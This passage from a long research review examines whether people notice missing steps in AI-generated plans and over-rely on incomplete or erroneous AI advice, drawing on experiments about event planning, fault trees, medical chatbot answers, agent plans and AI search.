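The problem disappeared when the researchers assigned advice at random. In Study 2, more self-confident people wrote somewhat more complete plans, with no clear sign that advice changed this (p = .154). They were also more likely to include the deleted steps, by about 5 percentage points for each standard deviation of self-confidence. That is close to the 7 points lost through the advice. Confidence in the AI made no detectable difference to whether people included the deleted steps.

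### Does a low restoration rate mean that people didn't notice?

In Study 2, people who saw advice left out 82% of the deleted steps, and people who saw no advice left out 75% of the same steps. Most of these steps would have been left out even without the advice, so the 82% figure doesn't measure how often people failed to notice that a step was missing.

Few people planning a camping trip mentioned how to get there, which may be partly due to the scoring. GPT-4 had to judge whether the plan explicitly covered how everyone would travel to the site and whether each person had a way of getting there, so someone who wrote "drive up on Friday after work" could fail. People planning an imaginary trip also leave out what they take for granted. None of the participants had to carry out their plans, whereas a real host would presumably notice beforehand that nobody had been invited.

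The best argument that people overlooked the gaps is that they added the missing steps less often than people with no advice included them. If many readers had noticed that the camping plan didn't mention transport, they should have included it more often than people with no advice, because the gap would have reminded them. Adding a line would have taken a few seconds, and the bonus rewarded complete plans. So probably not many people both noticed a missing step and added it.

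Some participants may still have noticed the missing step and not added it, perhaps because five cents wasn't worth the trouble. The researchers asked participants how good the ready-made question was and what they would have asked instead, but not whether anything was missing from the answer. Someone who pasted in the plan without reading it would have produced the same result. That probably needs a different remedy from reading the plan carefully and judging it complete.

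Nobody saw a complete plan either, so the copying and confidence figures can't show whether the gaps made people trust the advice any less.

### Can we trust GPT-4's scoring?

The researchers do not report checking GPT-4's decisions about the deleted steps against human ratings. Language models can be poor at judging omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested models on pairs of medical notes that were identical except for one error. The models were fairly good at scoring the flawed note lower when it contained added or altered information, with results of 0.79 to 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. When the error was a missing fact, the results were only 0.50 to 0.63.

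The models did better when they first listed the facts that should be in the note, then checked for each one. The event-planning experiments used this easier kind of question. The researchers named the step, asked GPT-4 whether the plan mentioned it, and had GPT-4 copy out the relevant text before giving a final answer. But the two improved methods that Fox and colleagues tested still caught only 24.6% and 36.9% of notes with an omission, so GPT-4 may have given some plans credit for steps they didn't contain.

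Such mistakes would matter most if they affected one group more than the other. Plans written with advice covered more of the model answer, so they contained more text that GPT-4 could mistake for the missing step. If GPT-4 wrongly counted the step as present more often in those plans, the real difference between the groups was larger than 6.8 points.

The deletions have a similar problem, because it is hard to remove every trace of a fact from a text. When Fox and colleagues tried this with medical notes, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. If the dinner plan still mentioned guests replying, for example, someone who copied it might have got credit for invitations without thinking about them. This too would make the advice look less harmful than it was.

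This wouldn't be hard to check, because the plans are public. A few people could read a sample and compare their judgements with GPT-4's. They could also calculate a restoration rate for each step. Colombatto and colleagues report only one rate for each group, so we don't know whether the advice made people forget invitations or mainly made them forget music.

### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

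Colombatto and colleagues posted their paper in October 2025. It does not seem to have been published in a journal or replicated yet, and no other experiment seems to have deleted steps from everyday advice and compared people who read it with people who got no advice. The closest later study asked people to review AI-written plans with planted faults, including a missing step, so its participants knew to look for problems.

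People who are looking for omissions may be reasonably good at finding them. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed medical notes with planted errors and caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors. But physicians know what a medical note should contain, while someone planning their first camping trip may not know what the advice should cover.

A replication would also need a more recent sample. When the researchers collected their data in 2024, 35% of the people in Study 1 and 45% of those in Study 2 had never used generative AI. Many said afterward that they had never thought of using it to plan an event. People who now regularly use it this way may have learned where its plans tend to fall short, but they may also copy more, as the frequent users in Study 1 did.

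## Do people take an incomplete plan for a complete one?

Colombatto and colleagues did not ask participants how complete they thought the plans were. Someone who pasted in the camping plan may have believed it covered everything, or may have thought it was good enough for an online study. Most research on whether people mistake partial information for the whole predates chatbots, and the best-known experiment is about cars that won't start.

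### A diagram with branches missing

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Engineers use them to estimate risks such as a leak from buried nuclear waste, and they can underestimate a risk if they forget to include one of its causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people allow for causes that a diagram leaves out. They describe the method and results again in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

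The researchers showed college students a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named causes and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Two shorter versions each left out three of the named causes. The students estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips were due to each branch in the diagram they saw. Every student read that the named causes "probably don't cover all possibilities".

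| Delays per 100 blamed on | Full diagram (93 students) | No starting system, ignition or mischief (29 students) | No battery, fuel system or engine (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
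| "All other problems" if students had fully allowed for the gaps | | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Students with the full diagram blamed the starting system, ignition and mischief for 39 delays in 100. If the students who couldn't see those branches had fully allowed for them, they would have added the 39 to "all other problems":

19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8

They put only 14.0 there, and gave most of the missing delays to the causes still on the page.

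Even 14.0 makes them look more alert than they were. The estimates had to add up to 100, so every remaining branch would grow if students simply ignored the missing ones. If they had divided the 100 delays in the same proportions as the full-diagram group, "all other problems" would have received:

7.8 / (26.4 + 19.3 + 7.6 + 7.8) × 100 = 12.8

So these students hardly allowed for the gaps. The students without the battery, fuel and engine branches did slightly better. Their figure was 22.7, compared with the 16.7 expected if they had ignored the gaps.

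The researchers repeated the test with garage mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full diagram and put 6.0 delays under "all other problems". Sixteen saw the version without the starting system, ignition and mischief, and put 21.5 there. Ignoring the missing causes would have given 9.7, and fully allowing for them would have given 44.1. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh, because the mechanics made about a third of the adjustment needed, while students with the same diagram made about 4% of it. With so few mechanics, though, the difference could be partly due to chance.

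The required figures come from other people's guesses, and nobody checked them against repair records. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a cause more important when the diagram split it into two branches. Naming a cause may also make it seem more important. If so, the students with the full diagram gave the named causes too much weight, and 46.8 is too high a standard. Either way, people's idea of what goes wrong with cars depended heavily on what the diagram listed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

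### Did people forget the missing causes, or trust the diagram?

At least three things could explain why people put so little under "all other problems". One is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A driver who doesn't see the ignition on the diagram may not think of it.

Ambiguous wording could produce the same numbers even if people forgot nothing. If the diagram has a battery branch but no branch for the starting system, a driver who thinks of a corroded cable may count it under "battery". Similarly, a host might read "finalise the guest list" as including the invitations and see no gap in a plan that never mentions them.

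The driver may also trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the main causes, and conclude that any others are unlikely. That inference would be sensible if the source were reliable. It would also matter a lot for AI advice, because people who trust a chatbot might assume they don't need a step it leaves out.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate these explanations. To test the effect of trust, they varied how credible the cover story was. To isolate availability, they watched people come up with causes, and to measure ambiguity, they watched people sort causes into categories. Availability was a widespread problem, and ambiguity made it worse when the causes or categories were unclear. People had definite ideas about what a credible fault tree should look like, but Russo and Kolzow could not trace any of the underestimation to credibility.

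The event-planning experiments fit this result, since participants' confidence in the AI made no detectable difference to whether they included the deleted steps. But a laboratory cover story doesn't closely reproduce the experience of getting useful answers from a chatbot for months, so trust could still matter more for AI advice than it did for a diagram of car trouble.

### Deciding with half the arguments

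In the fault-tree experiments, researchers used participants' estimates to infer what participants thought was missing. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked people more directly whether they had enough information. They recruited 1,501 people in the United States through Prolific and kept the 1,261 who passed an attention check. Participants read about a school whose water supply was drying up, then recommended either merging it with another school or keeping the two separate.

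A control group of 252 people read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Another 503 people read only the neutral point and the arguments for merging, and 506 read only the neutral point and the arguments for staying separate. The people with one-sided articles had no way of knowing that the other arguments existed.

People who had read only the case for merging or only the case against it rated their information as highly as the control group did (difference 0.00, 95% interval −0.021 to 0.022). The average rating was 0.69 out of 1. They also felt just as competent to decide. Yet the missing arguments greatly changed what they recommended. About 88% of those who had read only the case for merging favoured it, compared with 55% of the control group and about 23% of those who had read only the case against.

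Half of the people with one-sided articles then read the arguments they had missed. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that these readers would stick to their first opinion. Most did, but about a third changed their minds. Overall, the group ended up favouring merging about as often as the control group, so people could use the missing information once they had it.

People who had read only one side were also more confident in their recommendation, at 0.71 out of 1 compared with 0.65 in the control group. The control group may have been less confident because they had read conflicting arguments, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that knowing less makes people more confident.

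*First Impressions* (2026), a study of online shopping, supports this reading. Shoppers saw an AI summary and user reviews of a product, and could say whether they had all the information they needed. When the summary and reviews agreed, 89.3% of responses indicated that they did, compared with 80.6% when the two conflicted. Shoppers seem to have treated disagreement as a sign that they needed to know more. The nine remaining points of a dinner plan without invitations are consistent with one another, so readers get no such sign.

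The school experiment has some weaknesses as evidence about completeness. Only one of the five ratings averaged in the main scale concerned the quantity of information. The others covered relevance, believability, importance and trustworthiness, and an argument can score well on all four even if the reader has seen only half the case. A separate, more relevant question was whether people understood enough of the key details. The average answer was about two-thirds of the way up the scale in every group.

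People didn't think they knew everything, either. They gave middling answers when asked whether they still had questions about the school, and their curiosity about a second article averaged 70 out of 100. They apparently thought they knew enough to make a recommendation, which is a weaker belief than thinking they knew all the relevant facts. A host could likewise think a plan is good enough to start with and still expect to add to it.

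Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that the result may seem obvious, since nobody could have known what the article left out. They reply that people are often in that position in real life. An earlier experiment by the same team, also about merging two schools, had similar results. Neither experiment shows what happens when people already know something about the subject, as most people do about having friends over for dinner.

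### When patients and doctors rate the same answers

Medical researchers have asked patients and doctors to rate the completeness of chatbot answers. If patients tend to take incomplete answers for complete ones, we might expect them to give higher ratings than doctors do, but the results are mixed.

In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening* (Maida, Mori and colleagues, 2025), ten people aged 50 to 69 wrote four questions each, then judged GPT-4o's answers. They called 97.5% of the answers complete. Five experts rated the answers' completeness 4.2 out of 5 on average. The experts' lowest average, 3.8, was for questions about how to get started with screening, which are the closest of the four types to a request for a plan. But the ten people could only answer yes or no, so we can't tell whether they were more generous than the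 experts or just had a less precise scale.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, got almost the opposite result. They took 4,257 written consultations between cancer patients and doctors, and had GPT-4 answer the same questions. Three oncologists and a panel of 20 cancer patients rated both sets of answers:

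| Answers | Oncologists: fully complete | Patients: fully complete | Patients: at least moderately complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, explaining symptoms or results | 97.3% | 5.8% | 94.8% |
| Doctors, explaining symptoms or results | 93.6% | 11.2% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, treatment decisions | 97.6% | 3.4% | 64.7% |
| Doctors, treatment decisions | 96.9% | 9.6% | 88.1% |

The 97% and 6% figures aren't directly comparable, because the two panels answered different questions. The oncologists had three options for rating whether an answer left out anything clinically significant. The patients had five options for rating whether it dealt with everything that was asked, and they rarely gave doctors the top mark either.

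On treatment decisions, the oncologists found GPT-4's answers about as complete as the doctors' answers, while the patients found GPT-4's clearly less complete. So patients don't automatically accept a chatbot's answer as complete, at least if, like everyone on this panel, they have been through treatment and have consulted oncologists in writing before.

In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, patients and physicians both rated ChatGPT's answers about inflammatory bowel disease as more complete than those written by doctors.

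None of these overall ratings shows whether patients can tell when something is missing. The oncologists in the cancer study found omissions in only 108 of GPT-4's 4,257 answers, so the patients had few omissions to notice. A better test would be whether patients rated those 108 answers lower than the rest.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, compared answers by accuracy rather than completeness. Four physicians graded answers from GPT-3, an older model, and 96 members of the public then rated a selection without knowing who had written them. On a five-point scale for how complete and satisfactory the answers were, the more accurate AI answers averaged 4.03, the less accurate ones 3.77 and doctors' answers 3.55. Readers evidently didn't find the less accurate answers much less complete, but the scale mixed completeness with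 satisfaction, and an inaccurate answer can still cover everything. The answers also averaged only about 40 words, much shorter than a typical plan from a chatbot today.

Experts' ratings of completeness also vary. In the same study, physicians who didn't know who had written the answers rated AI and doctors about equally complete, while those who did know gave the AI lower marks. Researchers also disagree about what "complete" means. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* collects definitions from studies of medical chatbots, and they range from answering all the patient's questions to including everything important for safety. An answer could easily meet one of these definitions and not the other.

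### How much is a plan like a fault tree?

A fault tree with a branch for "all other problems" covers every possible cause. The students had to divide all 100 delays among the branches, so a low number in that branch meant that they thought little was missing. A list of suggestions isn't necessarily meant to be complete, and a host can think that all nine points in a dinner plan are good ideas without believing that there are only nine things to do. Her willingness to use the plan is therefore a weaker measure of how complete she thinks it is than the students' estimates were for the fault tree.

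People might reasonably expect more from advice presented as "a complete checklist for your dinner party" than from advice presented as "some ideas to get you started", and a confidently worded numbered plan probably falls in between.

In other ways, the fault-tree task should have made it easier to allow for gaps. The researchers warned students that the list was probably incomplete, gave them a place to record what was missing and removed half of the named causes. A dinner plan usually has no place to record what is missing, and it may lack only one point in ten. If people make so little allowance for gaps in the easier task, they may well make less when they read a plan.

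Knowing the task could help the host notice missing steps. The mechanics allowed for more of the missing causes than the students did, and the experts who reviewed AI answers about scholarly papers in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* all raised some kind of incompleteness without prompting. They worried that readers who didn't know a paper would not realise that the answer had ignored an important section. Someone who often has friends over is more like the experts than someone planning a first camping trip, who is closer to those readers.

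People can also treat a chatbot's first answer as a draft, as Wang and Liu's participants did when they asked for more detail. Participants in the fault-tree and event-planning experiments couldn't ask for more, so people who can reply may be less satisfied with a first answer than those experiments suggest.

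## Do people rely less on a plan that has gaps or errors?

A missing step could affect how much people rely on a plan, whether or not they notice it. A host who overlooks the missing invitations in a dinner plan may still follow it less closely, perhaps because it seems a bit sparse, while one who spots the gap may stop trusting the other nine points. Most of the evidence concerns what people do after they find a mistake, usually a false statement rather than an omission.

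No published experiment, including those on event planning, seems to have randomly assigned people to receive either complete AI advice or the same advice with a step missing, then compared how closely they followed it. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether an unnoticed gap changes reliance. The effect is probably small, because people can't react to a gap they haven't seen, except indirectly (if the plan looks short, for example). A host who follows a dinner plan that omits the invitations as closely as she would a complete one may never invite anybody.

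*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) offers some indirect support. It tested how people respond to flaws in a model's written-out reasoning, including missing steps. People seldom noticed the missing steps, which had little effect on their trust in the model or their agreement with its answer. The researchers suggest that readers may assume a missing step was too obvious to mention. But a missing step is more likely to make a plan fail than to make an argument reach the wrong answer.

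### Trust in sound and flawed plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people worked with an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks. For each of six everyday tasks, the agent, which used GPT-3.5, wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into a single action, such as a payment. It worked in a simulation, so no real money was spent. Three of the six plans had flaws.

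Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. About half of them, 127 people, had to accept the plans as written, so they all judged the same six. The researchers report how often trust matched plan quality, which makes it possible to calculate how many of these people trusted each plan:

| Task | Plan quality (1–5) | Trusted the plan | Correct result with no user involvement | Correct result with user involvement throughout |
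|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 96% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 85% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, 87% of participants trusted the flawed plans, and 87% trusted the sound ones. Across all participants, the correlation between a plan's quality and their trust in it was only 0.056, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

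The flawed plans were for different tasks from the other plans, which could have hidden an effect of plan quality. But they were all for tasks that people in a pilot study considered riskier, and participants generally trusted a plan less when they saw more risk, so the difference in tasks should have made them trust the flawed plans less.

Flawed plans often still led to the right result, though. The credit card plan scored only 3 out of 5, yet the agent got the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. Across the study, plans that scored 3 or 4 led to a correct result in 59% of cases, compared with 66.7% for plans that scored 5 and 1.8% for the worst plans. The researchers counted trust in any plan that scored below 5 as misplaced, which seems too strict.

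The currency task is the most relevant to omissions. The user wanted to make two transactions, and the plan put both in the same step. Because the agent took only one action per step, it left out one of the transactions every time. Someone who checked the plan against the request would have found both transactions. To notice the problem, people had to remember the one-action rule, which the researchers had explained in a tutorial, and see why it mattered.

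After the agent carried out the currency plan, about 54% of the people who couldn't edit it said they trusted the process to give a correct outcome, down from the 84% who had trusted the plan. Some of them probably noticed that a transaction was missing. Across all six tasks, the correlation between plan quality and trust rose to 0.258 at this stage, so people seem to have judged the agent's actions somewhat more accurately than its plans. Someone using a dinner plan wouldn't see it carried out until the evening of the dinner.

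### What people did when they could change the plan

The other 121 participants could edit the plans before the agent started by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps. Some participants also supervised the agent as it worked, and could approve each action, give feedback or choose a different action.

Editing the plan helped a little with the currency task, raising the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%. The plan had an overloaded step that needed to be split. Most people evidently didn't split it, even though the screen had a button for this and they earned a small bonus for a good plan. One participant reported mostly leaving the plans alone because "they looked fine".

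People also made correct plans worse by editing them. The alarm plan started with a perfect score of 5, but after editing it averaged 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. Results were correct 95% and 89% of the time in the two groups without editing, compared with 75% and 82% in the two groups with editing.

Supervising the agent was more useful on the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could overrule it got a correct result about 22% of the time, compared with about 5% for people who couldn't. Overall, the gains and losses from involvement nearly cancelled out. Accuracy was 54% with no involvement and 56% with involvement throughout, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who got involved also found the work more demanding and felt less confident.

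Participants used the delete button 394 times and the add button 183 times. This suggests that people given a plan to improve spend more effort on its existing steps than on finding missing ones. It doesn't prove that they thought the plans were complete, because deleting a step is easier than thinking of a new one, and some people complained that the plans were too detailed.

### Plans that people can check for themselves

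People respond to a plan's quality when they can check the plan line by line. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study with 30 participants, used puzzles in which a robot has to move balls between rooms. One planner was a conventional solver, a search program whose plans were always correct. The other was GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for half of its plans to be wrong.

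Before learning whether each plan was correct, participants rated their trust in the solver at 5.68 out of 7 on average, and in GPT-4o at 3.97. Afterward, the ratings were 6.27 and 3.85. Participants judged two plans from each planner, so by the second plan they already knew whether the first was correct. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference between 5.68 and 3.97 came from participants spotting errors themselves and how much from the researchers pointing them out.

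Participants spotted many errors themselves. They correctly accepted or rejected an average of 1.52 of GPT-4o's two plans, where guessing would give 1. This kind of puzzle has a definite start and finish, so a reader can follow each ball from room to room and see that a skipped move leaves one in the wrong place. Readers can't check a dinner plan this way for a missing step, such as inviting the guests.

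Chen and colleagues also tested explanations, one of which told participants that a plan was wrong because the robot had missed the steps for moving a particular ball. With explanations, people judged an average of 1.76 of the two plans correctly, but their trust in the planner hardly changed. The improvement is less impressive because the explanation revealed whether the plan was correct, and participants read it before deciding. In the plain GPT-4o condition, they had to decide first.

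In another version, participants could have GPT-4o rewrite part of the plan. Their trust afterward averaged 4.45, compared with 3.85 without rewriting, while their accuracy fell from 1.52 to 1.38. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, people who ask a chatbot for another draft may come to trust the plan more even when it hasn't improved.

In an earlier study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) used a program rather than human judges to check plans for puzzles such as stacking coloured blocks, and found that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. They argued that people often give the benefit of the doubt to plans that sound plausible but wouldn't work, especially wedding plans and recipes. Models have improved a great deal since then, but plausible wedding plans are still just as hard to check.

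### After people find a mistake

Once people know about an error, they usually trust the AI less, but many keep using it. *AI Hallucinations in Tourism* (Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez, 2026) asked 1,004 students at a Spanish university to imagine planning three days in Barcelona with ChatGPT. All of them saw ChatGPT's suggestions for sights, a restaurant and a route. A randomly chosen half also read that one sight was not near another, the restaurant did not exist and the route was a bad idea.

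The students who learned of the errors, which included a restaurant that doesn't exist, rated ChatGPT's accuracy only slightly lower than the others did (3.93 versus 4.53 out of 7). They also trusted ChatGPT less, and students with less trust were less willing to follow the itinerary.

The researchers found no significant direct effect of the errors on willingness to follow the itinerary. In this kind of analysis, a direct effect is what remains after setting aside the effects that pass through accuracy, usefulness and trust, so it doesn't mean that the errors made no difference. The path through trust alone was:

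effect of errors on trust × effect of trust on intention = −0.279 × 0.704 ≈ −0.20

The direct effect was +0.11, which canceled more than half of that. The other reported paths were tiny, so the overall drop in willingness was probably about 0.1, which is small on a seven-point scale.

A bad outcome seems to affect reliance more than an error in the plan does. In a second experiment with 241 students, Rejón-Guardia and colleagues added a short account of what happened when someone followed the advice. Willingness to follow the itinerary averaged 3.33 after a bad outcome and 4.94 after a good one. But the errors themselves may explain part of this 1.61-point difference. Of the 170 students who saw errors, 123 read about a bad outcome and 47 about a good one. The researchers don't report this split for the 71 who saw no errors. If all 71 were counted as having a good outcome, everyone in the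 bad-outcome group saw errors, while most of the good-outcome group did not.

Repeated errors have a more gradual effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid money to use an AI tool after seeing it make mistakes. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People who saw errors on easy tasks bid slightly less than people who saw them on hard tasks, but the difference could be due to chance. This suggests that leaving out something obvious, such as the invitations, might not put people off more than leaving out something obscure.

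People differ in how much they say AI errors reduce their trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of respondents said that encountering false AI output had not changed their trust, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a large one. Some of those who reported a large loss hadn't known about the problem until the survey showed them an example. People who already expect mistakes have less reason to lose trust when they find one.

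A programming experiment separated reliance on bad advice from reliance on the advice that came next. According to its registered protocol, *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, participants wrote code for three tasks. For each task, they then saw code from the AI assistant GitHub Copilot and could revise their own. Afterward, they learned how many tests their code and Copilot's had passed. For one group, Copilot's advice on the second task referred to data that didn't exist. On the third task, all participants received good advice.

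In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) expected people with more AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI works and where it fails, to reject bad advice more often and then return more readily to good advice. They report that these people took less of both good and bad advice, though the difference was larger for bad advice.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the experiment, reports that 542 US programmers took part. It gives a reduction in advice-taking of 5.6% on the second task, where the advice was bad, and 9.4% on the third, where it was good. These figures are second-hand, but the pattern is plausible because people had to find the fault themselves during the second task, whereas the test results had revealed it by the third. If the figures are right, discovering the fault mainly reduced people's use of good advice.

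### Do people forgive a missing step more easily than a false statement?

No study seems to have compared how much trust people lose when they discover an omission with how much they lose when they discover a false statement. *Critical or Compliant?* found that trust held up better when reasoning contained omissions than when it contained some other flaws, but people seldom noticed the omissions, so this is weak evidence of how much trust they lose when they do notice one.

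People may be more forgiving of omissions than of errors. A restaurant that doesn't exist casts doubt on the other restaurants in an itinerary, because the chatbot may have invented those too. Leaving the invitations out of a party plan doesn't make its menu or shopping list less accurate. The host may blame herself for giving too little detail, or assume the chatbot left the invitations out because they were obvious. She can also fix the plan in a few seconds by adding a line.

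But a host who notices that the invitations are missing has good reason to suspect that the plan lacks other steps too, even if she has little reason to doubt the nine points it includes. In the second event-planning experiment, the dinner plan also lacked a step for preparing the home, so adding the invitations would not have completed it. A single trust rating can't separate trust in the plan's steps from trust that the plan is complete, so a study of omissions would need to ask about them separately.

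### When is it reasonable to keep using an incomplete plan?

Using a plan with a known gap can be sensible if the plan is still better than what the user would have written alone. He and colleagues count it as overreliance when people use AI that is wrong or performs worse than they would, and as under-reliance when they reject AI that would do better. By that standard, a first-time camper who would have thought of five of the ten necessary steps is right to use a list that contains nine.

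The difficulty is that the advice may cost the user the one step that matters most. In the second event-planning experiment, people with advice gained about 2.4 steps on a list of 20 and lost about 0.2 of the deleted ones, which makes it possible to estimate the trade-off. If an ordinary step is worth 1 and a deleted step is worth *w*, the advice was worth having on balance when:

2.4 > 0.2 × w, or w < 12

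A deleted step would therefore have to matter about 12 times as much as an ordinary one for the average person to be better off without the advice. Music at a dinner party clearly doesn't matter that much, but invitations probably do. The estimate is rough because GPT-4's scoring may have exaggerated people's gains, and some of the extra steps may also have been important.

Users can follow a plan and still add to it. A host whose nine-point plan omits the invitations can follow all nine points and add the invitations herself, which gives her a better plan than either she or the chatbot would have produced alone. Her reliance is high and reasonable. Another host may follow the same nine points just as closely and forget the invitations, which she would have remembered without help. She relies too much on the plan because she fails to add what is missing, not because she accepts a false statement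 that she should have rejected.

For this reason, how much of the plan people copied can't show whether they relied too much on incomplete advice. A better measure is how far restoration fell below the unaided baseline. In the second event-planning experiment, it fell 6.8 points below.

Being generally suspicious of advice helps less than finding the gap. The people who edited the sound alarm plan made it worse, and the programmers who had received bad advice apparently used less of the good advice that followed. In two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, people classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging participants to be distrustful tended to make their performance worse, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, an account from the researchers' centre, TRR 318.

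How much checking is worthwhile depends on how serious the consequences of a missing step could be and how easily the user can fix it later. A party host can put music on after the guests arrive, but a camper who forgets to reserve a site may have to drive home. Someone who has never planned a camping trip will also find it harder to judge how much to check, because they don't know how good their own plan would have been.

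## Is this the same as overreliance on wrong AI answers?

The two problems are only partly the same. Someone who follows a wrong answer and someone who follows a plan with a missing step both stop at what the AI gave them, and both may do worse than they would have done alone. But readers can look up a wrong statement, which they can't do with a step that was left out. Researchers have studied wrong answers much more thoroughly than missing steps, so it matters which findings about wrong answers also apply to missing steps.

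### Choosing a car with AI search

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people in the United States to imagine they ran a delivery service and had to choose between two SUVs at a time. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length. Fifty-one people, chosen at random, used a search tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences. The other 39 used a conventional search engine, which returned links.

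Each person made five choices. The AI tool was usually right on the first four, and its users chose correctly about 95% of the time, compared with 92% for the search-engine group. They were also faster, taking 1.6 minutes per choice compared with 3.4, and enjoyed the task more.

The fifth choice involved a Toyota 4Runner. The AI tool tended to give the car's cargo space with the back seats up, but the task called for the space with the seats folded down. In the AI group, 47% chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search-engine group.

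In the AI group, all 27 people who got wrong information chose the wrong car, and all 24 who got accurate information chose the right one. Most of those misled by a single query had pasted the whole question into the search box. People who put the question in their own words tended to get a correct answer, so they never saw the error. Nobody who received a wrong answer tried again, and the AI group rated their results as just as reliable as the search-engine group rated theirs.

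In a second experiment, with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues tested colour highlighting as a warning. They used GPT-3, an older model that provides a probability for each number it writes. One group saw improbable measurements in red and the rest in green, another saw only the red highlighting, and a third saw plain text. On the choice where the model's first answer was likely to be wrong, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlighting and 58% of those who saw both colours.

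The colours worked because they made people check. Among people who began that task by asking the tool to compare the two cars on both measurements, 15 of 31 in the colour groups sent a useful follow-up query. In the plain-text group, 2 of 19 did so on that task or the one before.

Checking was unusually effective, though. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query on that task except the first, so asking a second question usually fixed the problem, whereas an ordinary chatbot might repeat its mistake.

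### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could get advice from the AI model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong, so following its advice was not a sensible way to save effort.

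In the experiment with the largest drop, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people with AI declined 3%. In the other four experiments, when nobody had money at stake, the rate fell from 17–36% to 1–6%. It fell just as sharply when the advice appeared automatically as when people had to ask for it.

Across the three experiments that scored accuracy, people with no money at stake also did worse with AI, answering 9.2% of the questions correctly compared with 27.5% without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it, on a scale of 0 to 100.

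The fourth experiment also shows how much money helped. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The share of wrong answers in this table comes from subtracting the other two figures from 100%:

| Fourth experiment (843 people) | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 40% | 32% |
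| AI, no money at stake | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI, money at stake | 16% | 76% | 8% |

At these rates, people with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions:

6 × (0.16 − 0.76) × $0.10 = −$0.36

People without AI would lose about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would lose nothing. Money made people more careful. They asked the AI for advice on an average of 4.5 out of six questions, down from 5.3, and got more answers right, but they still did much worse than people without AI.

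According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, Wharton researchers found that people accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time. None of these figures shows how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers arranged for the AI to be wrong. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the film questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, all of them failed the hardest question but often got the others right.

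People planning a dinner make a similar judgement when they decide that their list is finished, although they have no "I don't know" button. They may keep going because they feel something is missing. A chatbot's plan that looks finished could remove that doubt, as a fluent answer does. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Catching fewer of the AI's mistakes

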